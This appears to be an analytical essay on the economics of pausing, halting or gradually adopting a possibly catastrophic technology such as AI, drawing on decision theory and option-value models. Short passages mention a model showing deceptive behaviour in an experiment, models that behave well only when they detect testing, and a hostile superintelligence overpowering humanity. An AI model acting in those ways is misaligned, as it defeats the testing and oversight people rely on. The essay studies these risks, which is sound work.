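A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the American system in which pilots confidentially report dangerous incidents. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed following distance. The finding did not reach the right officials at the aviation regulator, who did not act until after several accidents. In the two-state example, if the planner hears about only half the unambiguous warnings, the value of running the technology until a warning falls from 57.9 to 57.2, and the chance that a dangerous technology kills before it is halted rises from 25 to 40 percent. The same figures apply if the planner hears about every warning but each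 has an even chance of leading to a halt.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. In a later paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks afterwards (quoted in Schneier on Security, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, 2015).

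Elmore (2025) argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that AI safety advocates rely far too much on a small disaster to win people over. Elmore's example is an experiment in which an Anthropic model showed deceptive behaviour. Safety researchers had expected such a finding to be a clear reason to shut down AI development, but they disagreed about what it meant. This is roughly what we would expect in the ambiguous case, because people who start with different beliefs can all triple their estimated odds of danger and still end up on different sides of the cut-off.

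Deciding beforehand what would count as a reason to halt should help, though *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that disagreement over whether AI has crossed a threshold can block action. It recommends working out in advance who would detect a given crisis, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need. If halting takes a year after an unambiguous warning, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that the technology kills everyone in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a prompt and clear warning may have little effect on companies in a race.

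### What silence is worth

The case for running a technology until it gives a warning assumes that dangerous technologies give warnings. Suppose instead that some have the same 10 percent hazard but give no sign of trouble before extinction. The table shows how much this matters if the other dangerous technologies give unambiguous warnings at a rate of 30 percent a year.

| Share of dangerous technologies that never warn | Value of running until a warning | Probability of danger after ten quiet years |
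|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 57.6 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 56.4 | 2.1% |
| All | 55.0 | 3.9% |

If a tenth of dangerous technologies are silent, meaning they give no non-fatal warning before a catastrophe, the probability of danger after ten quiet years is about three times as high as it would be if none were silent. Silent technologies account for nearly 70 percent of that probability. Ten quiet years rule out most of the dangers that would have given a warning, so further quiet years are mainly evidence about the silent ones, and the only evidence they add against those is that no catastrophe has happened.

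The worst AI failures could well come without warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would give no warning because humanity would already have lost by the time it acted. Warnings would have to come from much weaker systems, and people could easily blame such incidents on something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly as a defence.

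On the other hand, forming a plan to overpower humanity is much easier than carrying it out. Developers will probably build many flawed systems before one that could succeed, and a flawed system might try too early and fail in public. *Preparing for a warning shot* claims only that partial or ambiguous signals before a catastrophe look increasingly plausible, not that clear ones are likely. I find it hard to see how anyone could be confident that the share of silent dangers is below a tenth, and judging by the table, even a tenth matters a good deal.

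Warnings may also become rarer as systems improve. Developers look for many of them in tests, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use grew steadily with size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that size mattered less than instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. If that is right, larger models won't automatically be harder to test, but the way companies train them could still make them so. Neither study covers the leading companies' strongest models, which are not open.

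Suppose that a dangerous technology's warning rate starts at 30 percent a year and halves every two years, while its hazard stays at 10 percent a year. The chance that it kills before it produces a warning is about 53 percent, compared with 25 percent if the warning rate stayed constant. Even over unlimited time, it would produce fewer than one warning on average. The absence of warnings can therefore reduce the odds that the technology is dangerous by at most 58 percent, on top of the reduction from survival alone. At a constant warning rate, under three years without a warning would reduce the odds that much.

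Danger could also appear with little build-up. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses simple mathematical models to show how a small change in one parameter near a critical value could greatly increase the chance of extreme outcomes. Mild behaviour just below such a value would be poor evidence about behaviour just above it.

In some cases, surviving without a warning provides no reassurance. Suppose a safe technology causes false alarms at a rate of 10 percent a year, while a dangerous one, whose faults stay hidden, causes none. Each year of survival multiplies the odds of danger by exp(−0.1), but each year without a warning multiplies them by exp(0.1), because a safe technology would probably have caused some alarms by now. The two effects cancel, so a planner who starts with a 10 percent probability that the technology is dangerous still has the same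 probability after a century without a warning or a catastrophe.

A lack of warnings can also mean that incidents went unreported. Pilots have an incentive to report incidents because it gives them limited protection from punishment, but Tamuz notes that changes in the number of voluntary reports don't reliably show changes in safety. A drop in AI incident reports could likewise reflect fewer incidents, less testing or more secrecy.

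A technology may also start out safe and become dangerous later, for instance after an update. *Quickest Detection for a Poisson Process with a Phase-type Change-time Distribution* studies how to detect a change in the rate of events at an unknown date while balancing false alarms against the delay from waiting for more evidence. In the two-state example with unambiguous warnings, suppose a safe technology has a 1 percent chance each year of turning dangerous. During a long silence, the probability of danger then settles at 2.5 percent, where each additional quiet year lowers it as much as the chance of a new change raises it. If a dangerous technology gave no warnings, the probability would settle at 10 percent, and the expected hazard would stay at 1 percent a year however long the technology had run.

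## What is the option to pause worth when harm cannot be undone?

Some dangerous technologies may give no warning before they kill, so a planner may prefer to pause and study the technology before running it further. A pause delays the benefits, but the planner can still resume or halt for good once the results are in. Suppose that in the two-state example, ten years of research with the technology switched off would show for certain whether it is dangerous, leaving aside whether such research is possible.

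### The pause calculation

Welfare during the pause is 1 a year, so the ten years are worth 9.1. Afterwards the planner runs a safe technology and halts a dangerous one. That is worth 59 when the pause ends, or 48.3 today, which brings the total to 57.4. For a fully revealing pause of T years, the value is

50 + 9·exp(−0.02T).

If the planner learns nothing during the ten-year pause, the pause is worth only 54.1, because the planner then runs the technology ten years later with the same belief as before.

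| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Halt permanently | 50.0 |
| Pause for ten years, learn nothing, then run | 54.1 |
| Run at once and never halt | 55.0 |
| Pause for ten years and learn the truth | 57.4 |
| Learn the truth on the first day | 59.0 |

A pause that fully reveals the hazard rate is better than running the technology immediately if it lasts less than about 29 years. The limit is this long partly because running the technology raises welfare by only a fifth. If it doubled welfare, the pause would have to last less than four years.

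The limit also depends on how likely the technology is to be dangerous.

| Probability of danger | Value of running at once | Value of a revealing ten-year pause | Longest revealing pause that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.5 | 58.1 | 2 years |
| 5% | 57.5 | 57.8 | 12 years |
| 10% | 55.0 | 57.4 | 29 years |
| 15% | 52.5 | 57.0 | 61 years |
| 20% | 50.0 | 56.5 | No limit |

At 20 percent or higher, the planner has no reason to run the technology without more information. Pausing then gives up nothing, so the option to pause is worth having however long the pause takes.

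Warnings make a pause less attractive, because a planner who expects them can learn while collecting the benefits. If dangerous technologies give unambiguous warnings at a rate of 30 percent a year, running the technology until a warning appears is worth 57.9, slightly more than the ten-year pause. A pause that reveals whether the technology is dangerous would be better only if it lasted less than seven years. If half of dangerous technologies give no warning, that limit rises to 17 years.

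Research will probably not settle completely whether the technology is dangerous. If its findings are right 90 percent of the time, whether the technology is safe or dangerous, a ten-year pause is worth 56.3, and a pause is worthwhile if it lasts less than 22 years. If they are right only 70 percent of the time, even a one-year pause is hardly worth it. Below about 69 percent, the research is worth nothing, because even a finding of danger leaves the probability of danger under 20 percent, and the planner would run the technology anyway.

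### Two kinds of option value

Economists first studied this kind of problem for land. A valley that developers have flooded or built over may never recover, while an untouched one can still be developed later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that preservation has extra value if people may later learn what the valley is worth. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

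This extra value is the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of postponing a project when the planner expects to learn, minus the value of postponing it when the planner does not. For the ten-year pause it is 57.4 − 54.1, or 3.3. It would be zero if the planner already knew the hazard or if the research could not change the decision.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related measure for business investments in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773, so the option to wait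 is worth $173.

Their measure compares waiting with the best choice the firm could make if it had to decide now or never. In the two-state example, that choice is to run the technology at once, which is worth 55. The option to pause for ten years is therefore worth 57.4 − 55, or 2.4.

The two measures look so similar that Anthony Fisher tried to show they were equivalent, in work that began with *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). Traeger shows how they differ and how a planner should use each one. If the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, the planner should wait. The quasi-option value doesn't settle the question alone, because it leaves out the value of being able to start later even without learning anything, which Traeger calls the simple option value. The planner should wait if

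quasi-option value + simple option value > net present value,

where the net present value is the gain from starting now compared with never starting.

In the example, the planner should pause, because the net present value is 55 − 50, or 5, while the two option values add up to 7.4. One is the quasi-option value of 3.3. The other is 4.1, which is how much more even a pause without learning is worth than a permanent halt, because the planner can still switch the technology on afterwards. A planner who compared the net present value with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly run the technology at once.

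### Does expected learning always favour caution?

If the first decision is all-or-nothing and can't be reversed, the prospect of better information can only strengthen the case for waiting, since someone who has already committed can't use it. Epstein (1980) proves this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. For other decisions, irreversible harm and the prospect of better information don't necessarily mean that society should be more cautious now.

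The two-state example shows why. The value of running forever is 60 − 50p, a straight line in p, the probability of danger. A planner who has waited gets the larger of 60 − 50p and 50, so the graph of their value bends upward at p = 20 percent. Research spreads out the planner's later belief, to zero or 100 percent if it is fully revealing, but the average belief stays at 10 percent. Because of the bend, this spread raises the average value for a planner who has waited, while the average value of running forever stays the same.

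The proof works only if the first step rules out any later change of course. But a planner who runs a technology that gives warnings can still halt it, so information helps that planner too.

When the first step is a matter of degree, such as how far to scale up a technology, the answer depends on its marginal value. Let x be the size of the first step and J the expected value of the best later choices, given x and the planner's later belief. Epstein's theorem covers three cases:

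- If ∂J/∂x, the effect of a slightly larger first step on later value, is concave in the belief (its graph bends downward), better information makes the best first step smaller.
- If it is convex, better information makes the best first step larger.
- If it is neither, better information can move the first step in either direction, depending on the details.

Epstein applies this to a planner deciding how much farmland to turn into highways. Paving is irreversible, and the planner will learn more about the value of farmland before deciding whether to pave more. In this model, the more the planner expects to learn, the less they pave at first. The information matters only if some findings would lead to more paving and others would not. Similarly, a weak verdict on the two-state technology is worthless if the planner would run the technology whatever the verdict.

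Saving works differently in another of Epstein's models, where people spend some of their wealth now and learn about investment returns before deciding how much to spend later. Better information makes saving more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes people better off in the future, which is a reason to spend more now. With better information, people save more if their relative risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

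Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar dividing line for substances that may be harmful. People consume c₁ of a substance now and c₂ later. A fraction δ of the first amount remains harmful, and the total damage is x(δc₁ + c₂), where x is unknown. Scientists learn about x between the two periods. They asked whether the prospect of learning more should reduce c₁.

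The answer depends on two properties of v, the utility function for the second period:

A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

A is absolute risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike risk. P is absolute prudence, which measures how strongly a risky future makes them save. Better information reduces early consumption only if

P ≥ 2A at every level of consumption.

Better information has two opposing effects on how much people hold back now. It lets them adjust later consumption to the danger, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back. But because they will react to the news, their future consumption also becomes harder to predict, which leads prudent people to hold back more. The second effect outweighs the first if prudence is at least twice risk aversion.

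The condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if x has only two possible values, or if 1/A is a linear function of consumption. The last case includes the utility functions that economists use most. Gollier and colleagues show that, for any other utility function, better information increases early consumption for some risks and reduces it for others. The same conditions still guarantee that better information reduces early consumption when the process is irreversible, meaning that people can't remove the substance faster than it decays.

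With constant relative risk aversion γ, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1. Gollier and colleagues give an example in which research improves from uninformative to correct 70 percent of the time. At γ = 0.5, this improvement cuts early consumption of the substance from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if consumption can't be reversed. At γ = 2, the value Jones uses in the paper on safety spending, better information increases early consumption if it can be reversed. If it can't, early consumption may rise or fall.

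Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* that expected learning favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* presents the same results and states that expected learning does not favour caution when people are reluctant to shift consumption between dates. This fits the earlier models, in which high risk aversion also implies such reluctance.

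How much of this applies to AI depends on the kind of danger. If AI does gradual damage that people can later limit by using less of it, the model of a harmful substance is a reasonable guide, and the prospect of better research does not automatically justify slower use today. The model fits extinction poorly, because nobody can make up for it by consuming less afterwards. The choice between pausing and running a technology that may kill without warning is much closer to Epstein's all-or-nothing case, where expected learning favours waiting.

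### A halt can be irreversible too

Preventing harm may also involve costs that nobody can recover. A power company that installs filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies the tension between emitting less to avoid permanent damage and investing less in pollution control to avoid wasting money. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both kinds of irreversibility. Ignoring the sunk cost biases the analysis towards acting now, and ignoring the permanent damage biases it towards delay.

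Pindyck works out when society should adopt a policy that permanently ends emissions at a fixed, unrecoverable cost. In Pindyck's model, the harm from each unit of pollution drifts randomly over time. Because the harm may fall after society has paid, society should wait until it is well above the level at which benefits first equal costs. If the harm has no trend and a yearly volatility of 20 percent, and the discount rate is 4 percent, Pindyck's formula puts the threshold for acting at twice the break-even level.

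A permanent halt to AI would resemble this policy, so uncertainty is a reason to delay making a halt permanent. A temporary pause avoids both irreversible mistakes, so this reason for delay doesn't imply that the technology should keep running in the meantime. Pindyck's result also comes from a model in which society survives the wait. Sims reports in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility is often larger than the environmental one, but that comparison may not hold for extinction.

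In the two-state example, permanently halting a safe technology loses 10, and running a dangerous one forever loses 40 compared with halting it. The technology is nine times as likely to be safe as dangerous, so the expected loss is 9 from a mistaken halt and 4 from mistakenly running it. A permanent halt is therefore the worse policy at these odds, even though extinction is by far the worse outcome. Someone who valued survival more highly could reach the opposite conclusion.

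A revealing ten-year pause is worth 57.4 and a permanent halt is worth 50, and the difference comes entirely from being able to lift the pause. In practice, a pause might become permanent even if the research found no danger. A revealing ten-year pause is still better than running at once if the chance of this is below 32 percent. The limit is 39 percent for a five-year pause and 17 percent for a 20-year pause. It seems that a well-designed pause could stay below these limits, though the chance would be hard to estimate for any real pause.

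### Bostrom's case against a long delay

The two-state example treats a year of delay as a small loss of welfare, but Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 620 million in ten years. If advanced AI could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, many people who die during a pause would otherwise have lived, and resuming later would not bring them back. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, since the patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die in the meantime.

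In Bostrom's basic timing model, people die at a rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. Launching carries a single risk of killing everyone, and safety research lowers that risk by a constant percentage each year. If β is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, remaining life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place as soon as the risk is no higher than

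(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + β).

Faster safety progress lowers the acceptable risk, because each year of waiting then buys more safety.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is no higher than | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
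| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses slowly. A few years are enough if the research progresses quickly, but if it barely reduces the risk, waiting mostly means that more people die of other causes.

These results depend heavily on how much successful AI would extend people's lives. Suppose it raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from eight months to almost 11 years. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent if waiting brings no safety progress.

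Bostrom argues mainly against a long or badly timed delay. Researchers can probably learn most about safety once they can study the system they intend to launch, so a pause at that stage should be more useful than an earlier one. In one version of the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, at 25 percent for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk is 20 or 50 percent when the system is ready, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If it is 80 percent or more, the best pause lasts 6.3 years.

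In another version, building the system normally takes five years, and safety improves slowly during that time. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan assumes that a finished but unlaunched system is safe to study, which may not be true.

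Bostrom also considers a planner who does not know the initial risk and learns about it from imperfect tests. The planner should then launch early if the tests go well and late if they go badly, rather than on a fixed date. In one scenario, testing moves the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after the system is ready, and the average risk at launch falls from 20 to 17 percent. In another, testing moves the average launch from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the average risk rises slightly. The planner is better off in both scenarios, provided they are willing to act on the results.

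A pause can also go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one when it would help. Development may move to secret projects, and if chips and algorithms keep improving, AI may advance dangerously fast once the pause ends. Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to become permanent if a leading company pauses alone, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. An international ban is more likely to last indefinitely, since a strictly enforced one would leave nowhere for development to continue.

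If we count only people already alive, as Bostrom does, dying during a pause is as final as extinction, and these results are a strong argument against waiting decades for small gains in safety. Future generations would still get the benefits of AI after a pause but would lose everything in an extinction. Bostrom notes that a 2003 paper of his showed that, when future generations count, very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. In the two-state example, lowering the discount rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent raises the longest worthwhile revealing pause from 29 years to about 800.

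## Does knowledge come from running the technology or from waiting?

Learning by running requires people to use the technology or scale it up, while learning by waiting requires neither and comes with time or research. The evidence people gain from surviving the technology's use comes only from running it, as do many warnings. A pause for research is useful only if people can learn about the danger while the technology is switched off.

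The best plan can depend on which kind of learning is available, even if the evidence is equally good. In the two-state example, suppose a dangerous technology gives unambiguous warnings at a rate of 30 percent a year, but only while it runs. The planner should start at once, which is worth 57.9. Now suppose that researchers would discover the danger at the same rate with the technology switched off. Waiting T years, and then running the technology until a warning, is worth

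50 + 9·exp(−0.02T) − 1.14·exp(−0.32T).

If the probability of danger starts at 10 percent, a planner who can learn while waiting should wait about 2.4 years, by which time the probability has fallen to 5 percent. If it starts at 30 percent, the best wait is almost seven years, but a planner who can learn only by running the technology should still start at once.

### If time alone brings the news

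In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, learning comes from waiting. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. With probability p, the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, however many sectors use the technology. While nothing happens,

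dp/dt = −λp(1 − p).

This is the survival update from the two-state example, except that the belief in danger falls even if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

A disaster harms only the sectors using the new technology, but with probability s such a sector can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up language models even after finding that the models harm learning.

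Let O and N be a sector's yearly output under the old and new technologies, growing at rates g_O and g_N, and let r be the discount rate. Using the new technology gains N − O now. A sector that gets stuck gives up its old output, worth O/(r − g_O). If the damage is D times the new output, with D at least 1, the sector also suffers a net loss worth (D − 1)N/(r − g_N). The planner should therefore adopt the new technology in that sector when

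N − O > pλs · [O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(r − g_N)].

The planner can choose correctly here by looking only at the next instant, although doing so was a mistake in the two-state example. Using the technology today does not affect what the planner will know tomorrow, so there is no reason to accept a loss now in order to learn.

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in D, the damage a disaster would do. The planner starts with the sectors where D is lowest and adds others as p falls. Adoption also tends to speed up. Expected damage is proportional to p times D, so each time p halves, the planner can adopt the technology in sectors where D is roughly twice as high. Once p is small, each halving takes about the same time, so the highest acceptable D rises faster and faster.

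In their numerical example, a disaster is coming with probability 20 percent, and if so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would get stuck, and damages range from one to five times output. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, and the two technologies start out equally productive. Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. Their formula gives the following path as long as no disaster happens:

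| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Faster growth brings the first adoption forward from year 18 to year 9, because the new technology becomes more productive sooner. After that, faster growth slows adoption, because the damage grows with the technology. A sector stuck with a faster-growing technology suffers larger losses every year. As g_N approaches r, the present value of those losses grows without limit, and the best level of adoption falls to zero.

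The size of this effect depends heavily on the numbers chosen. At 3.8 percent growth, r − g_N is 0.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent in the slower case, so the same damage counts seven times as much. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that faster growth speeds up adoption if damages are fixed or smaller than the new technology's output. If sectors differ in how productive the new technology is, rather than in how much damage it could do, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time instead of speeding up.

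Private firms adopt too quickly because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. A firm faces the same condition as the planner, but with a smaller damage term D. In one illustration, a firm counts only the square root of D, so it treats damage of five times output as 2.2 times output. Under the formula, full adoption then takes about 31 years instead of 43 in the slower-growth case, and 40 instead of 59 in the faster-growth case. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could be terrible for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would have little reason to wait.

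### If only use brings the news

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. A planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods, from none (x = 0) to full adoption (x = 1). Each unit brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner's initial probability that it is harmful is μ. If it is, the planner sees evidence of this in the first period with probability x. If no evidence appears, the probability of harm falls to

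μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ).

The planner learns more as adoption rises, from nothing at no adoption to the truth at full adoption. If μ, the probability that the technology is harmful, is 40 percent and the planner adopts half of the technology, seeing no sign of harm lowers that probability to 25 percent.

Suppose the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. Full adoption has an expected payoff of b − μd in that period. In the second period the planner keeps AI only if it is safe, which adds δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is the weight on the second period. Full adoption is therefore better than none if

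μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

With b = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.9, the cut-off is 66 percent, compared with 50 percent without learning. A planner who puts the probability that AI is harmful between those two figures should therefore accept an expected loss now to find out whether it is.

For such a planner, a small trial is worse than adopting either none of the technology or all of it. If μ is 60 percent, adopting less than a third of the technology can't reassure the planner enough to change the second-period decision. Adopting exactly a third loses about 0.07, while full adoption gains 0.16. Ten-year trials do badly in the two-state example for a similar reason, since the planner accepts a loss to get evidence and then makes little use of it.

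If adoption is irreversible, whatever the planner adopts in the first period stays in use even if it proves harmful. Partial adoption can then be best, because it provides some evidence while leaving part of the economy uncommitted. The best level, when it lies between none and all, is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)).

| Initial probability of harm | Without learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, irreversible |
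|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | All | All |
| 40% | All | All | 78% |
| 52% | None | All | 46% |
| 60% | None | All | None |
| 70% | None | None | None |

Irreversibility makes the optimist more careful, but a slightly pessimistic planner still adopts more than they would if they couldn't learn. Partial adoption stops being worthwhile at about 55 percent. (This cut-off and the 66 percent above follow from Gans's payoffs. The formulas in the 2024 version of the paper give higher figures.)

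Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" because it treats AI as something people can assess without releasing it. With lab learning, the prospect of learning more later doesn't change first-period adoption if adoption is reversible, and can only reduce it if adoption is irreversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, concludes that if people can learn only from real use, "the precautionary argument is turned on its head".

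The better assumption depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. Gans argues that such tests work less well when the effect depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but still change behaviour once millions of people use it. In schools, a test could instead overstate the harm, since it might show AI discouraging students but miss new ways of learning that take years to develop.

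Other models fall between learning by running the technology and learning by waiting. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a regulator who can require a limited trial before deciding whether to release an algorithm or withdraw it. *Technology Speed Limits* allows for learning both by scaling up and by waiting.

### What is left if the disaster is extinction?

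In both models, people survive the disaster and can react to it, which would be impossible after extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner switches half of the affected sectors back to the old technology, and sectors that never adopted the new one are unharmed. Gans's planner withdraws the technology, or at least stops expanding it.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, and a sector avoids the damage by not adopting it. If the disaster killed everyone regardless of who had adopted, holding back would protect nobody, and the planner should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. It is more natural to assume that the technology can kill everyone only if somebody runs it. But then ten years without a disaster while it is switched off are no evidence about the danger, and the planner's belief that it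 is dangerous no longer falls with time alone. The argument for waiting still works if research can provide the evidence instead.

Gradual adoption is also harder to defend. Suppose that in the two-state example both the benefits and the hazard are proportional to the scale of use. Running the technology at half scale for 20 years then carries the same risk of extinction, and gives the same survival evidence, as running it at full scale for ten. Half scale only makes everything happen more slowly, so if running is worthwhile at all, the planner should run at full scale. The case for partial use is even weaker if one escaped system could kill everyone, because the hazard might then depend very little on scale.

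Going slowly helps only if something useful doesn't slow down with it. Safety research might continue at full speed, for example, or small-scale use might produce warnings with little danger.

Gans's case for speed depends on someone being alive to withdraw a harmful technology. At a 60 percent probability of harm, full adoption was worth 0.16 only because the harm lasted one period. If the harm continued through the second period, the same choice would lose 0.38, and extinction would also destroy everything unrelated to AI. Running a technology that may kill everyone mostly provides evidence of survival, which never gives a planner a reason to halt. Gans's argument still applies to learning from non-fatal warnings. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the case for learning about those by running the technology seems strong.

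### Learning when one mistake is fatal

Computer scientists face the same problem when they design systems that learn. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which assumes that no mistake is irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask what a learner can do when some mistakes are. If it can learn only by trying things, the problem is hopeless, because any untried action might be disastrous and the learner cannot tell which ones are.

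The learner therefore has a mentor. At each step the learner observes a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The learner never sees these probabilities, but it tries to maximise their product, which is its overall chance of survival. The measure of success is regret, which is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's.

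Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step sets a much stricter standard than usual. Learning theorists are normally satisfied if the average error per step shrinks toward zero. But a learner with an average 1 percent chance of a fatal error per step would almost certainly make one within 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to shrink toward zero, not just the average. Similarly, humanity's long-run survival requires the cumulative hazard to stay finite, and a falling hazard rate alone doesn't guarantee that.

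Plaut and colleagues also assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one. Even so, they first show that, in general, a learner must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or, in the worst case, be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For the case where the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn from examples, they then give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both fall toward zero as the number of steps grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same approach, with an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations and gradually becomes self-sufficient.

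A doctor can mentor a medical AI, and a human driver can mentor a robotic car. It is hard to see who could mentor the first AI systems that are more capable than any human, since nobody has experience of running them safely. The learner is also guaranteed only to do almost as well as the mentor, which offers little protection if the mentor's own policy leads to catastrophe. A planner without a reliable mentor needs another way to learn without taking the fatal risk, and safety research is the obvious candidate.

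### What a month of safety research is worth

Research can show how dangerous the technology is. It can also make the technology less dangerous, and then a pause may be worthwhile even if the planner already knows the hazard exactly. Quasi-option value leaves out the benefit of safer technology because it counts only the value of better-informed decisions.

The economist Li Gan studies this second kind of knowledge in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where the main unknown is how much safety research achieves. As in the formula for state and step hazard, a stock of safety knowledge K multiplies the whole hazard by exp(−K). Three quantities determine whether a laboratory should pause:

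- m is the amount that a month of research adds to K.
- A is the cumulative hazard still ahead if development continues.
- w is the hazard of standing still, meaning the state hazard of the current system after allowing for existing safety knowledge.

A short pause of dt months adds w·dt to the cumulative hazard. It also adds m·dt to safety knowledge, which lowers every later hazard by a fraction of about m·dt and so saves mA·dt. The value of a month's pause, in cumulative hazard saved, is therefore

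v = mA − w.

During a longer pause, the hazard of standing still falls as knowledge accumulates. A pause of n months adds w·(1 − exp(−mn))/m while it lasts and removes A·(1 − exp(−mn)) afterwards, so it saves

(mA − w)·(1 − exp(−mn))/m.

This assumes that the laboratory then continues exactly as it would have done without the pause.

Gan applies the formula to the AI Futures Project's 18-month sprint, which starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. At the start, the remaining cumulative hazard is 1.386. Pausing then carries a hazard of only 0.00235 a month, while a month of research at the usual rate removes about 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The first month of a pause therefore lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.117. A 12-month pause lowers it by 0.875, which reduces the probability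 of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

The AI Futures Project judged that a system of government risk limits could reduce the danger to about 40 percent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match, so the 40 percent figure is not evidence that a pause would work this well. The 18 months and the 75 percent are also judgments, and Gan says that none of these numbers are estimates.

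The model is more informative about when and how to pause. The last column of the table shows the time after which starting a short pause would increase the risk. I calculated the 57 percent from the formula.

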